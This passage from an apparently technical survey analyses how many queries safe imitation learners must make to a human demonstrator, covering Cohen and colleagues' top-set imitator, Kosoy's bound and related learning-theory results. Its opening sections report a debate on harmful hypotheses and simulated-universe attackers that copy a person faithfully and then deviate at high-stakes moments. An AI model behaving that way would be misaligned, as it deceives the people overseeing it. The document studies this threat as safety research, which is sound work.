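Christiano accepted that the sketch settles the number of queries when the learner is Bayesian and the person's behaviour is deterministic, and he conjectured a larger bound for random behaviour. He listed the size of ε/δ first among the remaining problems and thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. In his earlier example, where every hypothesis except the true one is harmful, this ratio is N − 1 and Kosoy's learner queries as often as one that requires unanimity.

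Suppose the prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit. If the shortest acceptable model of the person is 100 bits longer than the shortest harmful one, the harmful one weighs 2¹⁰⁰ times as much. Christiano observed that a 100-bit difference would not be surprising if the models are a trillion bits long, since it would be only one ten-billionth of the total length. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would make the rule useless. If the learner had to make that many queries, it would need about 40 trillion years even at a billion queries a second.

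Cohen's best guess was that the difference goes the other way. A harmful program that passes for an honest one has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that works out the person's behaviour should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, so an accurate model of a person might appear inside a program that is shorter than the model. Cohen's argument would hold if the learner could use the same compression for its honest model, but Christiano regarded getting the learner to do this as the main difficulty.

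Cohen also pointed out that weight alone does not force many queries. A single harmful hypothesis with a million times the weight of the truth disappears after the first query on which it is wrong. A million queries would require a million hypotheses, or groups of hypotheses, that err on different occasions. Christiano replied that if one harmful program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ such shorter harmful programs, since anyone could lengthen the first by adding "garbage bits" or useful ones. Programs that differ only in unused bits make the same predictions, so one query removes them all. But if the extra bits specify when the program will deviate, each version can require its own query.

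The dispute then turned to when harmful hypotheses would err. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same moments, because some decisions matter far more than others. One query would then remove a whole group of them, and the number of queries could stay logarithmic. He doubted that this logarithmic phase would ever end, and thought that even a final phase with queries proportional to the ratio would not be "very bad". Christiano objected that a competent attacker would avoid a popular moment if the learner was almost certain to query then. He argued that if a billion such attackers faced a learner that could make only a billion queries, the learner would lose at least as much as it would from an attack at the billionth-best opportunity.

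Cohen thinks no single harmful hypothesis gains from using up the learner's queries, because only the harmful hypotheses that remain would benefit. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that they might coordinate anyway. Cohen agreed that a theorem's assumptions about their timing should be explicit, but feared that such an assumption might only restate his argument in mathematical notation. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on timing, so it still applies if the harmful hypotheses spread out their attacks as widely as possible.

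Christiano also worried about how much computation the rule would require. He expected efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case the rule could multiply the computation for each prediction by about ε/δ. At a ratio of 1,024, the learner might need a thousand times as much computation even in rounds when it did not query. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, but called her views on neural networks speculation.

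### Kosoy's argument about simulations

Kosoy first argued that a large ratio would be evidence about our own situation. Her argument concerns hypotheses in which the learner's data come from a simulation run by intelligent beings in another universe. These beings supply accurate data until an important decision, then make a false prediction that serves their own ends. A program encoding such a hypothesis can be short if the other universe has simple laws that lead to intelligent life.

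She thought the ratio should be moderate unless our laws of physics are much easier to compress as part of such a simulation. If they are, the simulation would explain our observations better than ordinary physics does, and we would very probably be inside one. She wrote that the risk from AI would then be "the least of our troubles".

Christiano rejected the inference that a universe is probable because a short program describes it. The shortest program that predicts well on a given computer may include reasoning about which parts of reality are worth attending to, but that does not make reality likely to work that way. The inference also requires the prior that programmers write down to match what they believe, and an attacker would look for places where the two differ.

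Kosoy later marked her comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as wrong. In a separate reply, she accepted Christiano's point about "bridge rules", the part of a program that locates the learner's data within the universe the program describes. An ordinary physical hypothesis needs many bits to do this. The simulators would deliberately choose a learner that is about to make an important decision, so a program that describes them can locate the data with far fewer bits. This difference could make ε much larger than δ.

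She proposed a different prior to cancel this advantage. It first picks a universe in the usual way, with shorter programs more likely. It then picks a random finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, to turn the universe's output into predictions. The number of states comes from a distribution with a very high average, so a long bridge rule barely lowers the prior weight of even an ordinary hypothesis, and a simulation gains little by having a shorter one.

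Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. Such a universe has a short description, and the automaton could use its free complexity to select whichever computation the attacker wanted. Kosoy calculated that the attacker would do worse this way than by writing the program directly. To select an n-bit program, an m-state automaton would need a particular structure that occurs by chance with a probability of roughly m^(−n), compared with 2^(−n) for writing the program directly. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, these are about 10⁻³⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁰.

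Even with this proposal, Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought that most flaws would change ε and δ in similar ways and leave the ratio about the same, and hoped to turn this idea into a theorem. Koen Holtman, who joined the discussion separately, was not convinced that anyone had found a tractable way to give harmless policies higher priors than harmful ones. He argued that no such ordering can hold for every way of encoding policies, though it might hold for some. He was more hopeful about imitating a person at a narrow task than about pursuing human values in general. No one in the thread measured the ratio for an actual learning system.

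### What initial training can change

To reduce the effect of a very small w, Cohen and colleagues suggest having the imitator watch the demonstrator for N rounds in a row before it acts, then treating the posterior at that point as the prior in the analysis. Their bound grows with about the fourth power of 1/w when they set α in proportion to w, so if these rounds make w a thousand times larger, the bound becomes about a trillion times smaller.

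Training works quickly if many hypotheses disagree early. When half of the weight is on one action and half on the other, a single observation doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. Twenty such observations raise it from 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. Cohen and colleagues also note that this fails when many hypotheses of similar weight almost agree with the truth, but one errs in the first round, another in the second, and so on. With 2³⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, a million rounds of training would remove only a million of them and raise w by about 0.1 per cent. They present the argument as informal and acknowledge that the worst case remains a weakness.

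Even successful training has a limited effect on ε/δ, because it can't separate the truth from harmful hypotheses that copy the person throughout training. Suppose training eliminates everything except the true hypothesis, with a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, and harmful ones with a total weight of 2⁻²⁰. The truth then holds 1/1,025 of the posterior, and more training won't change that unless a harmful hypothesis makes an error. The learner may still need to make up to 1,024 queries.

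Training rounds can replace the logarithmic part of Kosoy's count, but they are also queries, and many may fall on inputs where all the learner's hypotheses agree. For a trillion-bit model, the logarithmic part could reach a trillion queries if each answer only distinguished between two actions. Richer answers, such as the paragraph of text in Cohen's earlier example, could reduce that number considerably.

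## When the demonstrator's answers are random

Kosoy's bound applies to a person who always acts the same way in the same situation. Most people's answers vary randomly, so a single answer rarely refutes a hypothesis, and the learner may have to ask the same question many times. For rules based on unanimity, the number of queries is multiplied by a factor that depends on how close the hypotheses' probabilities are. For the top-set rule of Cohen and colleagues, the proven bound limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities and grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w.

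### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose one hypothesis gives a person a 60 per cent chance of ordering tea instead of coffee, and another gives a 40 per cent chance. An order of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and an order of coffee divides them by 1.5. If the first hypothesis is true and the odds start out equal, it takes about 85 orders on average to bring them to 1,000 to 1. If the two hypotheses give 51 and 49 per cent instead, the gap between them is one-tenth as wide and it takes about 8,600 orders, roughly a hundred times as many.

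Neither hypothesis ever leaves the version space, because both give every possible order some probability. A learner that required exact agreement would therefore query forever. To stop, it needs a tolerance τ for small differences, a small permitted probability of failure κ, and a threshold of evidence for discarding a hypothesis. The KWIK model of Li and colleagues already includes the first two.

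In the simplest case, the learner faces one yes-or-no question again and again, and must state the probability of "yes" to within τ. Each query shows it one random answer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a sufficient number of queries:

n = ln(2/κ) / (2τ²).

For τ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, this is 185 queries, and for τ = 0.01 with the same κ it is 18,445. The probability of failure, κ, matters much less, since dividing it by 100 only raises 185 to 415. Without noise, one query would be enough.

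### Forecasters and weighted sums

Now suppose that k forecasters each state a probability of rain every day. One of them is always exactly right, but the learner doesn't know which. A noisy version of the enumeration algorithm works as follows:

1. If all the surviving forecasts fit within an interval 2τ wide, give the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
2. Otherwise, query and observe whether it rains.
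3. For each pair of surviving forecasters, add up the squared differences between their forecasts over all the queries so far. When the total reaches 2·ln((k − 1)/κ), discard whichever of the two has the larger total of squared errors.

The true forecaster takes part in at most k − 1 of these comparisons. An argument like Hoeffding's shows that it loses each one with a probability of at most κ/(k − 1), so it survives them all with a probability of at least 1 − κ. Whenever the learner queries, at least one surviving forecaster is more than τ away from the true probability, which adds more than τ² to its total against the true forecaster. Each wrong forecaster can therefore cause about (2/τ²)·ln((k − 1)/κ) queries before the learner discards it, and the limit for all of them together is about

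(k − 1) · (2/τ²) · ln((k − 1)/κ).

With ten forecasters, τ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, each of the nine wrong forecasters can cause up to 1,039 queries, for a total of 9,351. Without noise, the limit for ten hypotheses is nine queries. As with the single-point functions, the worst case occurs when the wrong forecasters err on different days. If all nine are far from the truth on every day that the learner queries, 1,039 queries are enough to remove them all.

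Random answers also increase the number of queries needed to learn linear functions. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example learns only whether a road is open, and the chance that it is open is a weighted sum of three known numbers with unknown weights. Without noise, three suitable queries are enough to find all the weights. With random answers, the traveller can estimate each weight by repeating one of the queries [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. If κ = 0.05 is the total failure probability allowed across the three estimates, 240 repetitions of each query, or 720 queries in total, are enough to find every weight to within 0.1.

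These estimates are too rough for the list [1, 1, 1], where three errors of 0.1 could add up to 0.3. To reduce this error to 0.1 by this simple method, the traveller would have to estimate each weight to within 1/30, which takes 6,465 queries. Deductions that needed no extra queries in the noise-free case are now affected by errors in the answers they are based on.

### Asking only when the leading answer is in doubt

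A learner often needs only the most probable answer, so it can ignore small differences in probability that don't change which answer that is. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) use this to decide when the learner should query. The learner estimates the probabilities and updates its estimates by regression after each query. It also considers every model whose predictions on past queries have stayed close to the learner's estimates, meaning that the squared differences sum to at most a set limit.

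In the simplest version, the models output probabilities directly. Let Δ be the greatest distance between the current estimate and any of these models on the new input. Each answer's probability might be off by as much as Δ, so the learner queries if its leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by no more than 2Δ. If the lead is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, it doesn't query, because all the models it considers have the same leading answer. This is a form of unanimity in which the models have to agree only on the leading answer.

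Unlike in the protocol used so far, the learner here gives its best guess in every round, even when it queries. Sekhari and colleagues measure its errors by *regret*, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of someone who knows the true model and always gives the most probable answer.

Let g be a gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and let T_g be the number of rounds in which the true gap is g or less. Let E be a version of the eluder dimension for models with numerical outputs. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which some model can differ noticeably from the true one at each step while having nearly matched it on all the earlier inputs. For a finite class H, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

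queries ≤ T_g + E · ln|H| / g²,

regret ≤ g · T_g + ln|H| / g.

Both hold for every g, so the best choice of g gives the bound. The learner may query in every round where the person is nearly undecided, but wrong guesses in those rounds add little regret because the alternatives are almost equally likely.

Suppose a class has 1,024 functions and the person gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, so the gap is always 0.2. With g just below 0.2, the query formula gives about 1,700 for parity functions, where E is 10, and about 177,000 for single-point functions, where E is 1,023. The regret formula gives about 35 for both. Noise multiplies the unanimity count by the logarithm of the class size and by 1/g².

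The eluder dimension cannot simply be removed from the query bound. Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends on the star number, and illustrate it with a class of √T models in which the gap stays well above zero. Any learner that makes fewer than √T queries in T rounds has an expected regret of at least √T for at least one of these models. In a million rounds, a learner that asks fewer than a thousand times makes, on average, at least a thousand extra mistakes for at least one model. With the noise-free single-point functions, a learner could avoid the queries by risking one mistake, but this learner can repeat a mistake because it sees an answer only when it asks.

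Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several steps that restart after each attempt. For some tasks of H steps, a learner that only watches a noisy expert needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations, or about a billion for 30 steps. For example, an expert who takes the best action 60 per cent of the time completes all 30 steps correctly about once in 4.5 million attempts. A learner that can ask avoids this exponential growth because it can query the expert repeatedly about the situations it reaches itself. In a test on the standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learner performed as well as learners that don't choose when to ask, with far fewer queries.

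### The bound for the top-set imitator

Always giving the most probable answer can be poor imitation. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent picks restaurants for clients who want variety, so recommending the favourite every night would be a mistake. The imitator has to reproduce the agent's probabilities.

It takes each action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set assigns to it, and queries with the remaining probability, q. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of q³ over an infinite run is at most

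B = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

By a second theorem, the true hypothesis stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays there, the imitator's probabilities of taking each action by itself differ from the person's by at most q in total, so the imitator becomes more accurate as it asks less.

A smaller α strengthens the second guarantee but weakens the first. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the truth stays in the top set with probability at least 90 per cent, and B is about 4.8 trillion. Reducing α to 0.00001 raises the minimum probability to 99.9 per cent but multiplies B by a million.

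The second theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only if α is smaller than w, so B effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. With two actions and α kept at a tenth of w, B is about 48,000/w⁴. Halving w then multiplies B by about 16, whereas under the mass-threshold rule without noise and with β = 0.05, halving w adds 13 or 14 queries. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w "disappointing" and leave open whether a better bound is possible, with or without further assumptions.

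### Why the truth usually keeps its place

Random answers, unlike error-free ones, can lower the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, because the demonstrator may happen to choose an action that is more likely under a wrong hypothesis than under the true one.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.5 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, while its only rival gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. A "yes" lowers the true hypothesis's weight to about 0.36, and a "no" raises it to about 0.83. The inverse of that weight starts at 2 and becomes 2.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, so on average it is still 2.

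In general, the expected inverse of the truth's posterior weight never increases. The inverse starts at 1/w, and by a standard inequality for such processes, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. The truth belongs to the top set as long as its posterior weight is more than α, because the running total in the membership test cannot exceed 1.

If the truth does drop out of the top set, it may not return. The posterior changes only when the imitator queries, so if the remaining members agree in every later situation, the imitator stops learning and keeps acting on the wrong probabilities.

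### Where the cube comes from

The proof in Cohen and colleagues begins with a predictor that sees every action the person takes. This predictor averages the predictions of the n hypotheses with the highest posterior weights, in proportion to those weights. For any n, its expected total squared error over the whole run is at most 6/w + 3.

The imitator needs every member of the top set to be accurate, not just their average. The average of the first n hypotheses differs from the average of the first n − 1 only by including the hypothesis at rank n. If that hypothesis holds at least a fraction α of the first n hypotheses' combined weight, a large error in it would noticeably move the average, so its squared error is at most about 1/α² times those of the two averages. The top set has at most 1/α members, which adds another factor of 1/α. Together these steps give the bound α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

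Next, the proof adds up the differences between each action's true probability and the lowest probability that the top set assigns to it. This sum is the query probability q, and q² can be up to |A| times the sum of the squared differences. If the imitator saw the person's action in every round, the expected sum of q² would be at most B.

The imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries, which happens with probability q. A round in which the top set disagrees by q therefore adds only q × q² = q³ to the error total in the theorem. At q = 0.1, the round adds 0.001, whereas it would add 0.01 if the imitator always saw the action. Small disagreements can last a long time because the imitator rarely asks about them.

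### From cubes to queries

For a given sum of cubes over T rounds, the sum of the query probabilities is largest when they are all equal. This gives

expected queries in T rounds ≤ T^(2/3) · B^(1/3).

No learner can make more than T queries in T rounds, so the formula is informative only when T is greater than B. In the example where B is 4.8 trillion, it does not rule out a query in each of the first 4.8 trillion rounds. The formula guarantees that the imitator asks in at most a tenth of the rounds on average only when T is at least a thousand times B. In the example, that many rounds would take about 150 million years at one round per second.

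The same limitation affects the paper's main safety result, that events that would be very unlikely if the person acted throughout remain unlikely under the imitator. If the truth is in the top set, the probability that the imitator itself picks an action is never higher than the probability that the person would pick it. The imitator also lets the person choose with probability q, so its overall probability for any action is at most (1 + q) times the person's. These factors multiply over a whole run, so if the query probabilities added up to 5 in every run, no event could become more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely.

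Cohen and colleagues have only the T^(2/3) limit on the expected sum, and an unlikely event might make the imitator query for unusually long. Their final bound therefore shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the person. Since q is at most 1, an event can become at most 2^T times as likely in T rounds, and the theorem does not improve on this limit until T is at least about three times B.

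### The travel agency experiment

In a simulation of the travel agency, Cohen and colleagues observed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The agency has three clients, and a recommendation specifies four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an attractive setting for photographs. For each client and feature, the agent says "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. The first client needs a recommendation in a quarter of the time steps, and each of the other two needs one in a sixteenth. In the remaining steps nobody needs one, and every model predicts that the agent does nothing.

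A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than a hundred times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the set the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits the first time a recommendation lacks one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit in any run. About 12,300 of those steps would require a recommendation, so the imitator handled roughly 96 per cent of the recommendations by itself.

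There are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing. If the prior is uniform, w is 1/531,441 and B is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of the cubes can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem doesn't constrain the result.

A rough calculation gives a much better estimate. Suppose the true probability of a feature is 1/3 and a wrong model assigns it 2/3. Each "no" doubles the odds in favour of the true model, and each "yes" halves them. Since "no" is twice as likely as "yes", these odds double, on average, once every three answers. The wrong model's share of the weight falls below 10⁻¹⁴ after about 46.5 doublings, or 140 answers. If each client has at least one such feature, the three clients together require about 420 queries. The real number should be somewhat higher, since the imitator has to wait for the slowest of each client's four features.

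This estimate grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Changing α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double it, but would multiply B by 10⁴². The experiment's structure is favourable because the twelve probabilities are separate and every recommendation gives evidence about four of them. It does not include thousands of models that each differ from the agent on a different rare occasion.

### Where the logarithm is lost

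A logarithmic bound exists for random answers, but it limits prediction error, not the number of queries. The prediction is the mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities weighted by their posterior. If the learner sees every answer, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w), a result that *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* attributes to Solomonoff. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* gives a closely related bound that holds for any sequence of inputs.

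The proof resembles the one for the noise-free budget. The mixture includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so it gives any sequence of answers at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The logarithm of the true hypothesis's probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum over the rounds, and its expected increase in each round is at least the mixture's squared error.

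Predicting with only the heaviest hypothesis can be far worse. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) prove bounds of a constant times 1/w for several versions of this method, with constants from 2 to 32. They also show that the order 1/w is correct even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias and the true coin is fair.

For example, suppose the learner starts with equal weight on 1,024 coins. One is fair, and the others give heads with probabilities of 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on. After about 4ⁱ flips of the fair coin, the learner can't distinguish it from coins with a bias of around 2⁻ⁱ. If the flips include slightly too many heads, one of those coins fits them best. Predicting with that coin gives a squared error of about 4⁻ⁱ per flip for about 4ⁱ flips, so every coin on the list contributes a similar amount to the total.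 The mixture avoids this because most of its weight is on the hundreds of coins that are even closer to fair, and its total error is at most ln 1,024, or 6.93.

In this example the errors add up very slowly. After a million flips, only about the first ten coins have contributed, and Poland and Hutter note that the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/n for a number of steps exponential in 1/w. They regard cases where the error stays large for about 1/w rounds as more serious. The earlier "stop" and "go" decisions are a noise-free example of these more serious cases for a learner that follows the heaviest hypothesis.

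Cohen and colleagues observe that their bound resembles the one for the heaviest hypothesis. Their top set depends on a ranking that changes as answers arrive, so the proof has to allow for the advantage of choosing the best n hypotheses after seeing the latest answer. These advantages, weighted by the prior, add up to at most 1 over the whole run, but when a particular hypothesis is true they can count for up to 1/w times as much.

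The same conversion applies to information. We can measure what a query teaches the learner by the KL divergence between its posteriors before and after the answer. If the truth is drawn from the prior, the expected total over the run is at most the entropy of the prior, which is 6.93 nats for 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. This total is an average over the possible truths, and no truth contributes a negative amount. The expected total under a truth with weight w is therefore at most 1/w times the entropy, or about 7,100 nats here. A rule that queries only when it expects to learn at least a fixed amount would make a logarithmic number of queries on average over the truths, but this argument alone would not give a logarithmic bound for every truth.

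The mixture's small total error doesn't by itself limit the number of queries, because hypotheses can disagree widely even when their average is exactly right. Suppose the true hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2, while two wrong ones give 0.7 and 0.3 and have weights of 0.4 each. The mixture also gives 0.5, so it has no error, but the top-set imitator queries with a probability of 0.4 if all three are in the top set. If the answer is "yes", the weights of the wrong hypotheses become 0.56 and 0.24, while the weight of the truth stays at 0.2, as it would after a "no". A query can therefore leave the weight of the truth unchanged, whereas without noise every query under the mass-threshold rule raised it by at least a fixed factor, which could happen only a logarithmic number of times.

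### The top-set rule without noise

Noise is not the only reason that the top-set bound fails to be logarithmic. When the hypotheses give definite answers and the feedback contains no errors, a short argument shows that the top-set learner makes fewer than 1/(αw) queries:

1. The learner queries only when two members of the top set disagree, so the answer refutes at least one member.
2. That member's weight is at least α times the running total at its rank. The running total includes the heaviest hypothesis, which weighs at least as much as the true one.
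3. Without noise, all the surviving hypotheses keep their prior weights in proportion, so the refuted member had a prior weight of at least αw.
4. The wrong hypotheses have a total prior weight of 1 − w, so the learner can refute at most (1 − w)/(αw) members in this way.

Some classes nearly reach this limit. Let w be 0.01 and α be 0.001, and let the rest of the prior be split among about 98,900 wrong hypotheses that each weigh just over αw, with tiny differences to fix their order. The top set then contains the truth and the heaviest surviving wrong hypothesis. Suppose that on each input only that wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The learner queries and removes it, and the next heaviest takes its place. The learner makes about 98,900 queries, close to the limit of 99,000.

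In the table below, α is a tenth of w. The mass-threshold figures use a β just below w, so that both noise-free rules exclude mistakes. The last column shows B for two actions.

| w | Mass threshold, no noise: queries | Top set, no noise: queries | Top set, random answers: sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22 | 900 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | about 460 | 99,000 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 0.001 | about 6,900 | about 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

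Without noise, q is always 0 or 1, so the sum of the cubes equals the number of queries and the last two columns measure the same thing. In that case, the general theorem gives a limit of 4.8 trillion, while the short argument gives 99,000. These results don't show how much of that difference is needed to handle random answers and how much comes from the method of proof.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

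The imitator grew out of an earlier design for a reward-seeking agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about the world and one about a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent collects the most probable world-models until they cover a set share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent, then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

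The agent decides whether to query by drawing one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posterior and calculating how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the real mentor if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero. Disagreement among the models matters only if it affects how much reward the agent expects.

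The theorem on queries shows that the probability of deferring tends to zero, with probability 1, if the true world and the true mentor are among the hypotheses and rewards stay above some fixed positive level. It gives no rate, so even the sum of the cubed query probabilities may grow without limit, as it does when the query probability is 1/ln t. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for agent performance in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error.

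Their safety theorem does bound the probability that the agent's own action ever causes a given event for the first time. The bound applies to any event that has never happened, provided the agent's class of models is rich enough to describe it. The agent's hypotheses then include a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop once the event occurs. Let w now be the weight of the true world-model, and let c be the copy's prior weight divided by w. If the agent ignores at most a share s of the posterior, the probability is at most s/(c·w). With c and w both equal to 0.001, keeping this below 1 per cent requires s to be less than 10⁻⁸, so the agent must ignore less than a hundred-millionth of its posterior.

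Even then, the agent does not imitate its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However cautious the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer could eventually tell its choices from the mentor's.

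## What the bounds assume about inputs and feedback

When answers are definite and free of errors, the number of queries also depends on whether the learner finds out about its own mistakes and on who chooses the inputs. The unanimity rule makes no mistakes, so it loses nothing if the learner sees correct answers only after queries. But its query count depends heavily on the inputs. For thresholds on an interval, an adversary can force unlimited queries, while random inputs lead to only about 28 queries in a million rounds. The mass-threshold rule has the same query limit for any inputs, but it can repeat one mistake forever if it gets no feedback on its own answers.

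### Mistakes the learner never sees

If the learner sees the correct answer only after a query, the mass-threshold rule still makes at most (1/β)·ln(1/w) queries, because the rounds in which it answers leave the surviving mass unchanged. But its limit on mistakes no longer holds. For example, suppose the hypotheses are the 1,024 single-point functions with equal weights, β = 0.05, and the truly positive point arrives as the input 10,000 times. Only one hypothesis predicts "positive", so the learner wrongly answers "negative" all 10,000 times.

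The learner can fix this by checking some of its answers at random. Whenever the threshold allows it to answer but some surviving hypothesis dissents, it queries anyway with probability p. Let W be the number of rounds in which the answer it was about to give is wrong. The adversary has to choose each input before the learner decides whether to check, so on average the learner catches pW of these errors. Each error it catches removes at least 1 − β of the surviving mass, as a visible mistake would. It can therefore catch at most M of them, where M is the limit on mistakes with full feedback. It follows that

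expected mistakes ≤ M/p, and expected extra queries ≤ pT.

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and β = 0.05, M is 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the two limits balance when p is about 1.4 per cent, at about 141 mistakes and 141 extra queries. The threshold can trigger up to 135 more queries. Over a million rounds, the limits balance at about 1,414 each. Both totals now grow with the length of the run, but they shrink as a fraction of the rounds.

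### What a check is worth

A learner that follows the majority of hypotheses when it doesn't ask must be prepared to make nearly as many queries as there are hypotheses to keep its expected mistakes from growing with the length of the run. Helmbold and Panizza (1997) show this in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*. An adversary presents an input on which one of N hypotheses disagrees with the rest, and repeats it until the learner asks. If the learner is certain to ask eventually, the adversary makes the majority right, which removes only the dissenter, and does the same with another hypothesis until the learner has made N − 1 queries. If there is some chance that the learner never asks, the adversary makes the dissenter right, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit.

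Helmbold and Panizza also prove that if such a learner makes at most Q queries on average, and Q is at most N/3, an adversary can force at least 2T/(9Q) expected mistakes. For T = 10,000 and Q = 100, this is about 22 mistakes. In this example, the adversary divides the 10,000 rounds into 300 blocks, with a different hypothesis dissenting throughout each block, and picks one of these hypotheses at random to be true. With only 100 queries, the learner has at most a one-in-three chance of asking during the block in which the true hypothesis dissents. If it doesn't ask then, it is wrong for the whole block of about 33 rounds.

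For comparison, a learner that follows the majority and spreads its 100 queries at random makes at most 990 expected mistakes when N is 1,024. Helmbold and Panizza narrow the gap by making checks rarer when few hypotheses dissent. To keep the expected number of mistakes below m, their learner asks with probability

log₂N / (log₂N + m·log₂(1/r)),

where r is the dissenters' share of the surviving hypotheses. For N = 1,024 and m = 100, it asks 9 per cent of the time on an even split but only 1 per cent of the time when there is a single dissenter. A lone dissenter that turns out to be right settles everything at once, so the learner can afford to wait longer for that discovery.

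The paper also derives the best strategy for a hard limit on the number of queries. Suppose there are three hypotheses, two rounds and one query, and that one hypothesis dissents in the first round. If the learner always asks in that round, the adversary makes the majority right, and the learner has to guess between two hypotheses in the second. If it never asks in the first round, the adversary makes the majority wrong, and the learner makes a mistake. Asking with probability 2/3 limits the expected number of mistakes to 1/3 whether the majority is right or wrong. With ten rounds and one query, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes is three.

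Helmbold and Panizza say that any deterministic rule for asking would fail badly, because an adversary could make the majority wrong exactly when the learner does not ask. This is true of a fixed timetable. If the single-point learner checks every 71st answer, the adversary can show a different harmless point at each check and the truly positive point in all the remaining rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has ruled out 140 hypotheses and made 9,860 mistakes.

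A deterministic learner can count how often each surviving hypothesis has dissented without a check, and query when the current dissenter's count has reached 100. In 10,000 rounds, this allows at most 100 mistakes and 99 queries on the single-point functions. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) extends this kind of counting to other classes, using weights that grow exponentially. There, the learner sees the correct answer only when it predicts "positive", so a positive prediction also serves as a check. Similarly, a spam filter's errors are reported only for messages that reach the inbox. For a class of Littlestone dimension D, the paper's deterministic learner makes on the order of √(D·T·log T) mistakes over T rounds, while the best known randomized learner makes on the order of √(D·T). For single-point functions over infinitely many points, where D = 1, √(D·T) is 1,000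 for a million rounds, compared with one mistake under full feedback.

### When some inputs always need help

A small device may never become good enough to handle every input by itself. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, give the example of a smart speaker that can either classify a request or send it to a large model on a server. The speaker gets a reliable answer only when it uses the server. Each hypothesis in their class is a classifier that may abstain, and they compare the learner with the one that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. At least one classifier makes no mistakes, because the class includes one that always abstains.

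Gangrade and colleagues' learner discards every classifier it has seen make a mistake. If the remaining classifiers all give the same output, it uses that output. Otherwise it abstains with probability p and gives one of the suggested answers the rest of the time. With N classifiers, T rounds and a permitted failure probability κ, it makes at most 9N·ln(2N/κ)/p mistakes and abstains about pT more times than the best classifier. For ten classifiers, κ = 0.05 and a million rounds, choosing p to make these limits equal gives about 23,000 for each. The mistake limit includes the factor N because each classifier may cause its own series of mistakes before a random abstention reveals that it is wrong. When the input-answer pairs are drawn independently at random, a version that prefers classifiers with few abstentions replaces N with a logarithmic factor. Gangrade and colleagues leave open whether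 the same improvement is possible against an adversary without making another part of the bound worse.

The bound's dependence on T is settled, because the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of excess abstentions must be at least on the order of T, even when the data are random. To see why, suppose the same input arrives every round, and the learner has to find out whether the usual answer is always right or occasionally wrong. If the learner rarely abstains, it is unlikely to see an exception. The formula for this lower bound implies that a learner that averages 141 excess abstentions in 10,000 rounds when the answer is always right must average at least 12 mistakes in some case where the answer is occasionally wrong.

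In a test on gas-sensor data, the learner used eight sensors and could abstain to get the output of a model that used all sixteen. It also classified photographs from a standard image collection, where abstaining revealed the true label. In both tests it abstained about as often as the best of 600 classifiers, or less often. Every classifier in both tests made mistakes, so Gangrade and colleagues had to allow each one some errors before discarding it.

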